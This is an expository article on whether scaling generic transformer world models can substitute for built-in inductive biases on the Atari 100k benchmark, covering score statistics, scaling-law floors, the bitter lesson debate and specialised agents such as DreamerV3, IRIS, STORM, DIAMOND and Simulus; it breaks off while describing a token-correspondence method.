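# Can scale alone replace architectural inductive biases in data-efficient world models?

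## Learned world models and the Atari 100k benchmark

A world model is a learned model of an environment. Given the observations and actions so far, it predicts the next observation, the reward that comes with it, and whether the episode ends there. Researchers build world models mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for mapping observations to actions. With a good enough world model, the agent can do most of its trial and error inside the model's predictions and use the real environment sparingly.

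The idea of pairing a predictive network with a controller dates from around 1990. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave it the form that most current work starts from, with a vision component that compresses each image, a memory component that predicts the next compressed image, and a controller that chooses actions. In the paper's car-racing agent, the vision component had about 4.3 million parameters and the memory component about 420,000, while the controller had only 867. For a second task, dodging fireballs in a version of the shooting game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions and then moved it to the real game. Later papers have changed the names and most of the design but kept the division into a visual encoder, a dynamics model and a policy.

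### From a frame of Pong to a policy

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down against a computer-controlled opponent on the left. A side that misses the ball gives the other a point. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first side to 21 wins, so the agent's final score, its points minus the opponent's, is between −21 and 21.

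Each frame is 210 by 160 pixels in three colour channels, or 100,800 numbers, nearly all of them background. An encoder compresses the frame into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent. The encoder is usually the first half of an autoencoder, a neural network whose second half, the decoder, turns the latent back into an image. Training brings that image closer to the original. Because the decoder works only from the latent, the latent must keep what is needed to redraw the frame and can drop the rest.

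The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a distribution over latent values, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample of it. An extra term in the training objective keeps these distributions close to a standard normal. Nearby latents then tend to decode to similar images, which helps when the latents are predictions and slightly wrong. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) uses a plain variational autoencoder in a world model built from standard components to study the effect of size. Any such encoder has trouble with small objects. The Pong ball covers only a few pixels, so a reconstruction that omits it has very low average pixel error even though it is useless for playing.

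One latent fixes where the ball is but not which way it is going, so the dynamics model has to work from a history. Kim's is a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind GPT language models. A transformer takes in a sequence and, at each position, computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. "Decoder-only" means that each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so the network can learn to predict what follows. (The word has nothing to do with the decoder of an autoencoder.)

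The sequence in Kim's model runs latent, action, reward, latent, action, reward. Say the ball is heading for the agent's paddle and the last action was "down". From the sequence up to the last reward, the transformer outputs an estimate of the next latent, in which the ball should be a little further right and the paddle a little lower. Training compares that estimate with the latent that the encoder produced from the real next frame, and penalises the squared difference. Then the agent's action for the new frame joins the sequence, and the network predicts the reward as one of six categories: minus one, zero or plus one, each with or without the end of the episode. The penalty here is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the category that in fact occurred. The full objective is

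L = L_MSE + α · L_CE

where the first term is the squared error on the latent, the second is the cross-entropy on the reward, and α sets their relative weight.

In other designs, the autoencoder is a tokenizer that turns each frame into a short string of discrete symbols. The transformer then predicts the next frame symbol by symbol, much as a language model predicts text. *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, an agent that works this way. After 120 games of training, its world model took the first two frames of a real Pong sequence, along with the true actions that followed, and reproduced the path of the ball, both paddles and the change on the scoreboard.

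Once the world model works, the policy can train inside it. Each practice run starts from real play, which the encoder turns into latents. The policy picks an action, the model returns a reward and the next latent, and the policy uses that latent to pick its next action. This repeats for a set number of steps. Researchers call these trajectories imagination. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from them as if they came from the real game. Kim uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gradually raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. If the paddle moves down in time and the predicted reward some steps later is plus one, "down" becomes more likely in similar situations. In Kim's policy tests, a separate network supplies the rewards.

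A world model bases each prediction on the one before, so errors accumulate. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, dealt with this by ending each simulated rollout after 50 steps and starting the next from another real game state. They added an estimate of what the policy would have earned afterwards to the rollout's last reward. Rollouts of 100 steps gave slightly worse results.

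### Why a world model should save data

An agent without a world model (a "model-free" agent) needs real interaction for every attempt, whereas an agent with one needs it only to collect the model's training data. This difference matters most where interaction is slow, expensive or dangerous, as Oh (2026) argues for robots and self-driving cars in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. The same model of the dynamics can also be reused when the task changes. SimPLe, the agent of Kaiser and colleagues, took about 100,000 steps in each real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one, or roughly 150 simulated steps for each real step.

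A world model also gets more training signal from each frame. In Pong, the reward is non-zero only when a rally ends, but the dynamics model has a whole latent to predict at every frame.

The practical value of this is less clear. SimPLe at first needed far less data than Rainbow, a leading model-free agent, on almost all games. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for small data budgets, and Kaiser and colleagues report that each agent came out ahead on 13 of 26 games. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) later built an agent, described in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, that passed human level on the same budget without practising in a world model. A world model is therefore not the only route to data efficiency.

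### Online and offline training

Most world-model agents train online, in a loop. In SimPLe, the agent plays the real game with its current policy (random at first), the world model trains on the recorded frames, and the policy trains inside the updated model. SimPLe repeats this loop 15 times, with 6,400 real steps each time. Lu and colleagues call agents of this type Dyna-style, after an early algorithm that alternates in the same way.

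Repeating the loop gives the model data that early play lacks. A beginner at Pong loses most rallies almost immediately, so recordings of its games contain little about long exchanges until the policy improves. Repetition also corrects mistakes. If the policy has learned a trick that works only in the model, the next round of real play supplies frames in which the trick fails.

In offline training, the world model learns from a dataset collected once, and the agent does not play the real game until the final test. Kim uses this setup. For each game, a policy already trained extensively on the real game plays 100,000 steps with random actions mixed in, and models of every size train on that same dataset.

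Kim's offline set-up allows a cleaner comparison of models. In the online loop, a different model leads to a different policy and so to different data, and any of these could cause a gap in the final score. But the offline recording includes play far better than a beginner could produce in 100,000 steps, so Kim's scores are not directly comparable with those of online agents.

### The rules of Atari 100k

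Atari 100k is the usual test of data efficiency for agents that learn from images. It dates from Kaiser and colleagues' work on SimPLe. An agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari 2600 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes at 60 frames a second. SimPLe itself used slightly more, with 102,400 actions over 114 minutes. People usually round the limit to two hours, which Schwarzer and colleagues note is also how long the professional human tester practised before setting the reference scores. According to Micheli and colleagues, Atari agents without the limit usually train for 50 million steps, 500 times as many.

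Kaiser and colleagues chose the games pragmatically, keeping those on which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 steps. The list excludes Montezuma's Revenge, on which the standard agents of a few years earlier had scored zero. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 as games that do not require advanced exploration or memory. That is broadly fair, though Private Eye seems a poor fit because it spans many scenes and gives almost no reward in the first.

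The benchmark limits only real interaction with the games. It does not limit parameters, computing time or imagined steps, so a researcher can make a model fifty times larger without breaking the rules. The protocol has also stayed stable enough that results can be compared across years. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a world model based on diffusion (a technique from image generation), keeps the 26 games, the 100,000 interactions and the frame skip of 4. It uses frames of 64 by 64 pixels and five runs per game.

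### How to read the scores

Raw scores do not compare across games. A perfect game of Pong ends at 21, while a good game of Road Runner runs to tens of thousands. Papers therefore report a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0 and the reference human gets 1. For Pong, the tables in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) put random play at −20.7 and the human at 14.6. STORM, a transformer-based world-model agent, has a published Pong score of 11.0, which gives

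(11.0 − (−20.7)) / (14.6 − (−20.7)) = 31.7 / 35.3 ≈ 0.90

or nine tenths of the way from random play to the human. Kim uses a variant in which the policy that supplied the data takes the human's place at 1.

A perfect score of 21 at Pong would give a human-normalized score of only 1.18. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so the 414.1 that Micheli and colleagues list for EfficientZero gives a normalized score of 14.3. That one game accounts for 0.55 of EfficientZero's mean of 1.94 across all 26 games. Feigenbaum and colleagues say that Boxing and Krull inflate averages in the same way.

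The older remedy was to report the median score across games, but an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that the median is also noisy. They ran five well-known agents 100 times each on the whole benchmark, then drew small samples of those runs to see how much a reported median depends on luck. Most papers had used three or five runs, but estimating the median reliably took more like 50 to 100, which few groups have the compute to do. For at least one pair of agents, the published ranking may have put the worse agent first.

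Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools every run on every game, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 14. The mean is 2.1, mostly because of the last run, while the IQM is the average of the middle four, 0.45. If the 0.9 fell to 0.5, the IQM would drop to 0.35, but the median would stay at 0.4. With only a handful of runs, the IQM also has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, and Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish those intervals with the score.

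The choice of summary statistic can change how an agent compares with humans. IRIS has a mean human-normalized score of 1.046, an IQM of about 0.5 and a median below 0.3, so it is slightly better than the human by the mean but less than a third of the way to human level by the median.

Many world models tested on this benchmark have structure or training objectives chosen to suit such environments. They also differ widely in size, as Kim complains. Can a plain transformer and autoencoder match them within the same 100,000-action limit just by being larger?

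## What "scale alone", "inductive bias" and "substitute" mean

A model can be larger in several senses, and people often conflate them when arguing about scale. The dispute here is about the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A designer can add parameters by stacking more layers (depth) or by giving each layer longer lists of numbers to work on (width). Kim's single-game experiments change only the depth. The transformer grows from 2 layers to 96 at a width of 512, or from about 6 million parameters to about 300 million, while the autoencoder stays the same. The experiments therefore don't show what a wider transformer or a larger autoencoder would do.

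More data is another kind of scale, but Atari 100k rules it out by fixing the number of actions. Training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, is harder to separate from size. The usual estimate is that training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed during training. Training a model with fifty times the parameters on the same number of tokens therefore takes about fifty times the compute.

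Extra compute can also be used for more updates per sample, meaning more passes over the same recording. Kim's transformers are already trained this way. Each update uses 16 sequences of up to 144 game steps, and training stops early only after 100,000 updates without improvement, so even the shortest possible run would go over the 100,000 recorded steps about 2,300 times. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, a blog post from early 2023, says that reinforcement learning researchers had long used extra compute for more games or for revisiting old ones, because larger networks had not reliably made agents better.

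Pretraining on other data, finally, enlarges what a system has learned from without touching the 100,000-action limit.

"Scale alone" means adding parameters while keeping the data, objective and type of architecture the same. Training a larger network for the same number of updates also takes more compute.

### What the data leave open

Suppose a recording of Pong shows the ball bouncing off the top wall only at 20, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, and two world models both reproduce every frame exactly. One has learned the rule that the ball leaves the wall at the same angle it arrived. The other has in effect stored four cases, and treats any new angle like the nearest stored one. If a policy practising inside the models sends the ball up at 50 degrees, the ball comes down at 50 in the first model but at 45 in the second. A policy trained in the second model therefore puts the paddle in the wrong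 place in the real game and misses the ball.

Nothing in the recording favours either model. Testing them on held-out frames from the same recording would not help, because those frames show the same four angles. Which model a training run produces depends on its inductive bias: anything in the learning system, other than the training data, that makes it prefer some generalisations over others. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) gives a formal version, after the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The inductive bias of a learning algorithm A is a minimal set of assumptions B such that, for every input x,

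(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ A(x, D)

Here D is the training data, A(x, D) is the algorithm's prediction for x, and ⊢ means that the right side follows deductively from the left. In the Pong example, D and x alone do not determine the angle. Adding the assumption "angles of arrival and departure are equal" gives 50 degrees, while adding "new cases resemble the nearest old one" gives 45.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found something very similar with planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily. Instead, the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each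 slice of the data. Vafa and colleagues base their test on the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, the theorem is that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have generated the data. An algorithm can therefore only be good at learning some functions, and its inductive bias determines which.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the original transformer failed. That model had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so two neighbouring positions began as unrelated as two distant ones. In a small test on sine waves, lengthening the vectors beyond about eight numbers hardly improved the network's map of space. With all 7,000 bins, lengthening them from 32 numbers to 768 helped little and may have done harm, whereas cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal. Liu and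 colleagues then replaced the bins with raw coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that the network became robust to its own small errors. The resulting transformer fitted an ellipse to the whole past orbit, as Kepler did. When they also restricted its attention to the last few positions, it represented forces, as Newton did.

The changes that mattered were changes to the inductive bias. This doesn't prove that size never helps, because the vector-length result comes from a two-layer toy network and measures how well a linear readout recovers position.

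### Where bias comes from

Inductive bias can come from the architecture, where people usually look for it, but also from the tokenizer, as with the 7,000 bins, and from the objective, as with Kim's squared error on the latent. Suppose a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man reaches a junction and the previous frames give no hint whether it will go left or right. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two latents, which may not correspond to any frame the game can show. A larger transformer trained this way will only compute that average more accurately.

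*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) adds regularisation methods, data augmentation, training curricula and optimisation algorithms to the list. The optimiser matters because a large network can fit the same data exactly with many parameter settings, and the training procedure determines which one the network ends up with. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects this to double descent, in which held-out error rises and then falls again as models grow.

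Training data do not count as inductive bias under the definition, but choosing them can serve the same purpose, because designers can use the choice to build in what they know about the situations a world model must learn. Kim mixed random actions into skilled play so that the recordings would include both the later stages of a game, which random play never reaches, and recoveries from mistakes, which perfect play lacks. Under the published schedule, random actions become rarer as collection goes on and make up roughly 9% of the total.

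Some biases also forbid a solution, while others only make it less likely. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls the second kind "soft" inductive biases and argues that models can generalise well without the first. A soft bias towards equal angles would let a model learn the rule from a few bounces and still abandon it in a game where it didn't hold.

### Some hard cases

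Kim presents the model as minimalist and free of "domain-specific inductive biases". Its encoder does have inductive biases, but they are generic. The encoder is convolutional, which means it applies the same small filters at every place in the image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the assumptions behind this as locality (nearby pixels belong together) and translation invariance (a pattern means the same wherever it appears). Both suit Pong, where the ball looks the same anywhere on the screen. They also suit photographs and medical scans, and convolution has been a standard component for decades.

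The causal mask, the restriction that makes a transformer "decoder-only", is a bias about time. A world model that predicts step by step has no later frames to look at when it is in use, so every contender needs this restriction in some form, and it hardly matters for the dispute. Narrowing the attention window to a few steps matters more because it assumes that, in the given environment, the recent past is enough to predict what comes next. In the orbit experiments, narrowing the window changed what the network learned.

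Positional encoding tells a transformer where each item falls in a sequence. A single running count is generic because it works for any sequence. Some world models instead split each frame into a grid of tokens and label each token with its row, column and time step. These labels let the transformer easily relate a token to the same spot one frame earlier, a relationship it would have to learn if given only a running count. The labels are built from generic parts and could be used in all kinds of video models, not just those for Atari, but designers add them because the data are moving pictures. They are therefore a borderline case between a generic component and a domain-specific inductive bias.

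Weight decay, a standard regulariser, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, and so favours solutions with small weights. How strong it should be can depend on the model's size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens of text. At the customary setting of 0.1, the largest model did worse than one less than half its size. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes were tuned for each size, every increase in size helped, and the best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the customary one. The Atari sweep uses 0.1 at every depth, so if a deeper world model does worse there, the cause may be its size or a weight decay that was not adjusted for its size.

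The most awkward case is the loss that trains Kim's autoencoder. Besides comparing pixels, it compares how VGG16, an off-the-shelf image-recognition network trained on photographs, responds to the original frame and to the reconstruction. VGG16 wasn't trained on Atari, but it brings in what it learned from a large outside collection of images. The autoencoder also trains on frames from all 26 games, so even a "single-game" transformer receives latents that 25 other games helped to shape. These two facts don't undermine a comparison between a small and a large transformer, since both get the same latents, but they matter when the comparison is with a specialised agent trained on only 100,000 steps of one game.

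Since every learning system has inductive biases, the useful distinction is between standard components that a designer would use for almost any data and structure that a designer adds because it suits the environments to be predicted. Some design choices fall between the two.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that scale can stand in for added structure comes in three strengths.

- (a) Improvement: a larger generic model beats a smaller generic model on the same data.
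- (b) Parity: at some affordable size, a generic model equals a specialised one on the same data.
- (c) Redundancy: at large size, added structure is worth nothing.

"Substitution" ordinarily means parity. Improvement is a much weaker standard, since a generic model can keep improving with scale without ever matching a specialised one. Redundancy is a stronger standard than parity, because the specialised design can be scaled up too. A generic model of 300 million parameters might match a specialised one of 10 million but still perform worse than the specialised design at 300 million.

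Research outside Atari gives mixed support for the idea that scale makes architectural biases redundant. Much of it concerns equivariance, the property that when the input moves or turns, the output moves or turns with it. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured this property in 410 image classifiers. An architectural fix made them more equivariant, but larger models, more data and better training methods had a greater effect. This result favours generic improvements over architectural ones, although only larger models add parameters, and the learned equivariance weakened on images unlike the training set.

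Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry on a problem of colliding rigid bodies. The version with built-in symmetry learned from less data. The plain version could close that gap by training long enough on transformed copies of the examples, but it still did worse at every compute budget they tried. For forces between atoms, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that error falls faster with compute in architectures that respect more symmetry, so the gap widens with scale. Adding symmetry to the objective instead did not bring the same benefit. Their main runs used each of 34 million molecules once, so they don't test learning from scarce data, but the results are evidence against the idea that the advantage of built-in structure always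 disappears with scale.

### What a lower loss costs

A common formula for how held-out loss depends on size, at a fixed amount of data, is

L(N) = E + A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters. E is the floor, the loss that remains however large the model becomes. The other term is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.

If α = 0.1, cutting the reducible part by 10% requires a new size N′ with (N′/N)^(−0.1) = 0.9, so N′/N = 0.9^(−10) ≈ 2.9. A model of 300 million parameters would have to grow to about 860 million. Halving the reducible part takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the parameters. With α = 0.34, the value that Kim and colleagues quote from a well-known study of language models, the 10% cut takes only 1.4 times the parameters and the halving about eight times. So a claim that a generic model will catch up "with enough scale" means little until someone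 has measured the exponent.

The floor matters more. If the specialised model reaches a loss of L*, the generic model needs

N = (A / (L* − E))^(1/α)

parameters to match it, which has a solution only if L* is above E. Say the generic floor is 0.30 and the present loss 0.35. If the specialised model scores 0.29, no size will do. If it scores 0.31, the reducible part must fall from 0.05 to 0.01, and at α = 0.1 that takes 5^10, nearly ten million times the parameters. So parity can fail in practice even where the floor permits it.

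A floor like this appears to be real in the language-model experiments of Kim and colleagues, where the data were fixed. With tuned regularisation, their losses followed 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so a single model of any size could reach about 3.43 at best. Averaging the outputs of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a loss below 3.43, and the estimated limit as more models are added was 3.34. Both floors are extrapolated from a few points, but repeated runs moved the 3.43 estimate by at most 0.02, much less than the 0.09 gap between the floors.

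They then trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it also went below 3.43. A network of that size can evidently represent a better solution than direct training finds at any size. The floor therefore comes from the combination of data and training recipe, not from a lack of capacity. Getting below it also didn't require task-specific structure, since averaging several models is as generic a method as making one model larger.

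The formula cannot describe a loss that rises with model size. Its usual extension adds a separate term for data, B · D^(−β), which implies that a shortage of data raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when training repeats a fixed text, having less unique data hurts larger models more. If world models behave the same way, large generic models will find it hard to do well on a benchmark with two hours of play.

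### The bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known case for the generic side is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In Sutton's account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a plainer method that makes better use of cheaper computing overtakes it. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that designers should leave the system to discover space, objects, other agents and symmetries, among other things. But Sutton also describes modern vision networks, with apparent approval, as using only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so the essay does not call for a system with no bias.

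Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) had argued the opposite in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They say people come to a new task with "start-up software". By about two months, infants expect objects to persist, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. A child watching someone play a video game assumes the character on the screen wants something. Such expectations rule out most wrong hypotheses before learning starts.

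Their main example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a network that learned Atari games from pixels, trained on 924 hours of the game and scored less than 10% of what a professional tester scored after two hours of practice. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and reached about the tester's level within 20 minutes. The comparison is now dated, because the agent of Schwarzer and colleagues exceeds human level with the same two hours of practice and no start-up software of this kind. But the example still shows how much people learn in the first few minutes.

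Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent called EMPA on this principle. EMPA assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, rules for what happens when they touch, and conditions for winning and losing. It scores candidate rule sets by how well they explain what it has seen, and plans with the best one. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of 90 simple video games. A later version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90.

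A rough calculation shows where EMPA's advantage comes from. For games with ten kinds of objects, Tsividis and colleagues count over 3.6 × 10^37 possible rule sets. About 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of them, and a few hundred steps of play can supply many of those answers. A network with millions of free parameters has far more to learn. But EMPA looks for rules in a subset of the language the games were written in, and it receives a list of objects and their positions, whereas an Atari agent gets pixels. EMPA is about as well matched to its environments as a learner can be. Its result shows how much a correct prior helps, but not how to get one for Atari from images.

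Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind replied to Lake and colleagues in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), with arguments close to Sutton's. They doubted that anyone could write down the relevant knowledge for most domains. They also observed that built-in knowledge comes from the designer's own experience, so building it in amounts to a form of pretraining. But they welcomed general priors such as translation invariance. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lake and colleagues leave open whether start-up software is innate or learned.

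Sutton's examples seem to offer little support for his argument when data cannot grow. In chess and Go the rules are known exactly, so a computer can use extra computation to generate any amount of correct experience by searching ahead or playing itself. Speech recognition improved with what Sutton calls "huge training sets". The success of language models is also doubtful support. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) attributes it to the scale of human data as well as to computation, and quotes Sutton saying in 2025 that such models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

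Atari 100k rules out that route. The agent has to learn the rules from 100,000 actions, and extra computation spent on imagination only produces more experience of the learned model, including its mistakes. In the Pong example, the agent could not learn the true bounce at 50 degrees even from a million imagined rallies. Computation can still help when data is fixed. Kim and colleagues estimate that better regularisation, combined with larger and more numerous models, had about the same effect as training on five times as much text. So a version of the bitter lesson can hold with fixed data, but it concerns general methods that use computation well, and adding parameters is only one of those. Sutton's historical cases give little reason to expect that adding parameters will be enough by itself.

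### The argument in four premises

The case for substitution on Atari 100k needs four premises.

- P1. A generic backbone can represent the dynamics of the games.
- P2. With the data fixed, more parameters lower the held-out error.
- P3. Lower held-out error gives better play.
- P4. At some affordable size, the resulting play equals that of a specialised design on equal terms.

P1 looks the safest, at least for a transformer with enough layers and a long enough history, but it can fail. A model that must output one averaged latent can't represent a ghost that may turn either way, and a transformer can't track a ball that the encoder leaves out. The 300-million-parameter language model that learned from an ensemble is also a reason not to rely too heavily on P1, because a model may be able to represent a solution without finding it from the data.

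P2 is an empirical claim and may hold only for some games. It also depends on whether "more parameters" includes adjusting the regularisation to suit them. P3 can fail even where P2 holds. Held-out frames come from the same recording as the training frames, but a policy learning inside the model will reach situations the recording never showed, such as the bounce at 50 degrees. A model can also lower its average error by drawing the background better, which doesn't help the policy score points.

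The first three premises imply only the improvement claim, that larger generic models play better than smaller ones. Parity also requires P4, which concerns the floor. P4 is hard to check by comparing losses, because two designs with different encoders measure error in different latent spaces. Their losses have no common unit, so the comparison has to be in game scores. "Equal terms" means that both sides have the same number of real actions, recorded by comparable players, the same access to outside images and other games, and a similar amount of tuning.

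## Structure built into Atari world models, and what it adds

Premise P4 compares a generic world model with a specialised one, so we need to know what the specialised models contain and how much each part contributes. They differ mainly in how they compress a frame, how they retain information from earlier steps and what they are trained to predict.

### What each design assumes

DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues released in 2023, keeps the past in a vector of fixed size called the recurrent state. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, write its core as

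h_t = F(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z | o_t, h_t)

ẑ_t ~ p(z | h_t)

Here h is the recurrent state, z the latent, a the action and o the frame. The first line updates the recurrent state. In the second, the encoder produces a latent using the frame. In the third, the dynamics predictor predicts that latent without the frame, and imagination uses only this prediction. Training pulls the two distributions towards each other, so the encoder learns latents that are predictable as well as informative.

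Each latent is a set of categorical variables (32 variables with 32 options each in the standard version). This builds in the assumption that uncertainty in a game is a choice between distinct outcomes. When a Ms. Pac-Man ghost reaches a junction, the predictor can give left and right a probability of one half each and then pick one, whereas a model trained on squared error would output the average of the two.

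Training the encoder and the predictor together may have a drawback. In *Simulus*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) modified a close relative of DreamerV3 so that the dynamics objective no longer adjusted the encoder. Halfway through training, the original left the ball out of most reconstructed frames, while the modified version included it in most. They ran each version only once on each of four games, so the evidence is only suggestive.

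IRIS compresses each frame to 16 tokens, which assumes that frames consist of recurring local pieces. Its transformer predicts the tokens one at a time, basing each on those already chosen, so the pieces of a frame can be consistent with one another. This requires 16 predictions for every imagined frame.

TWM (Robine and colleagues, 2023) and STORM (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) give the transformer one latent per frame instead. STORM samples that latent from categorical distributions, as DreamerV3 does. It uses only two transformer layers, on the assumption that one latent per frame is enough and that the relationship between successive latents is simple. Sampling also trains the transformer to handle slightly wrong inputs, which it will receive during imagination. TWM has ten layers and takes latents, actions and rewards as separate tokens, much as Kim's model does.

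TWISTER (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) adds a harder task, contrastive prediction, to the training objective, because neighbouring Atari frames are so alike that a model can predict the next one fairly well by copying the current one. Given the current state and the actions that follow, the model has to pick out the true latent from several steps later among latents from other moments. This favours states that hold information about distant events. TWISTER's published mean score on Atari 100k is 1.62.

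DIAMOND (Alonso and colleagues, 2024) predicts pixels instead of latents, so no encoder can discard a small detail, such as the ball in Breakout, before it reaches the dynamics model. Its world model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce the next frame, guided by recent frames and actions. In the per-game scores that Cohen and colleagues collected, DIAMOND gets 132.5 in Breakout, against 31.1 for DreamerV3 and 15.9 for STORM. But in Bank Heist it gets 19.7 and DreamerV3 gets 648.7, so keeping detail doesn't help in every game. DIAMOND is also much slower. When Lu and colleagues reproduced both agents on the same type of graphics card, it took 145 to 150 hours per game and DreamerV3 took about four.

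Simulus, the agent of Cohen and colleagues, returns to tokens. It turns each frame into an 8-by-8 grid of tokens and predicts the whole grid at once. Its dynamics model is a retention network, a relative of the transformer that keeps a running summary of the past:

S_t = η S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

The last term is the newest item's contribution, and η, slightly below 1, makes earlier contributions fade. With the Atari settings, a contribution falls to about 37% of its original weight after 4 actions in the fastest-fading part of the network and after 16 actions, or about a second of play, in the slowest. Cohen and colleagues chose a slower fade for the survival game Craftax, and describe this choice as an inductive bias towards long-term memory.

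### Sizes and scores

A transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding its input and output layers. For the smallest transformer in Kim's sweep, with 2 layers of width 512, this gives 6.3 million, close to the 6 million Kim reports. The table's figures for the other transformers and for Simulus's retention network use the same rule. DreamerV3's figure covers its recurrent network of 512 units. Encoders and decoders add several million more in each case. The rule does not cover DIAMOND, whose network processes images, or EfficientZero.

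| Agent | Dynamics network (parameters, estimated) | IQM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWM | 8 million | 0.459 | 0.96 |
| DreamerV3 | 2 million | 0.487 | 1.12 |
| IRIS | 8 million | about 0.5 | 1.05 |
| STORM | 6 million | 0.561 | 1.22 |
| DIAMOND | – | 0.641 | 1.46 |
| Simulus | 8 million | 0.990 | 1.65 |
| EASimulus (Simulus with event prediction) | 8 million | 1.004 | 1.82 |
| Simulus with token correspondence | 8 million | 1.092 | 1.62 |
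| *Planning agent:* EfficientZero | – | – | 1.94 |

Unlike the other agents, EfficientZero searches through possible futures before each move in the real game. Cohen and colleagues left such agents out of their comparison, arguing that planning can be added to any model and usually requires a lot of computation.

Small score differences between rows mean little because the scores come from different papers. DreamerV3's published mean, for example, is 1.12 in this table but 1.25 in *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a Q-learning method. Every dynamics network in the table with a size estimate is about as small as the smallest in Kim's sweep, or smaller. Size does not explain the ranking within that range, because Simulus has twice the IQM of IRIS with a network of about the same size.

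### Keeping track of tokens

Predicting a whole grid of tokens at once is fast, but the tokens may not agree with each other as they do in IRIS, which predicts them in order. The problem is easy to see in Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional Minecraft-style survival game whose screen is a grid of tiles, each of which becomes one token.

Suppose a zombie stands on the middle of three grass tiles and is equally likely to step left or right. The transformer correctly gives each outer tile a 50% chance of holding the zombie and the middle tile a 100% chance of being grass. But it samples each tile separately, so a quarter of the time both outer tiles get a zombie, and a quarter of the time neither does. More parameters would not help, because the probabilities are already right and the error comes from sampling the tiles separately.

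*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the sampling directly. Its method, ITC, adds a step between the predicted probabilities and the finished frame, without changing the transformer or its training loss. Each token in the new frame must either be copied from the previous frame or be newly generated by the transformer.

The method first scores every option. Let p_j(k) be the probability that the transformer gives to token k at position j, and let u_i be the old token at position i. The scores, or affinities, are

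copy from i to j: p_j(u_i) − c_d · D(i, j)

new token at j: max_k p_j(k) − c_w

D is the squared distance between the two positions. The method allows copies only where D is at most 4, so a token can move at most two places. The constants c_d and c_w set the penalties for moving a token and for generating a new one.

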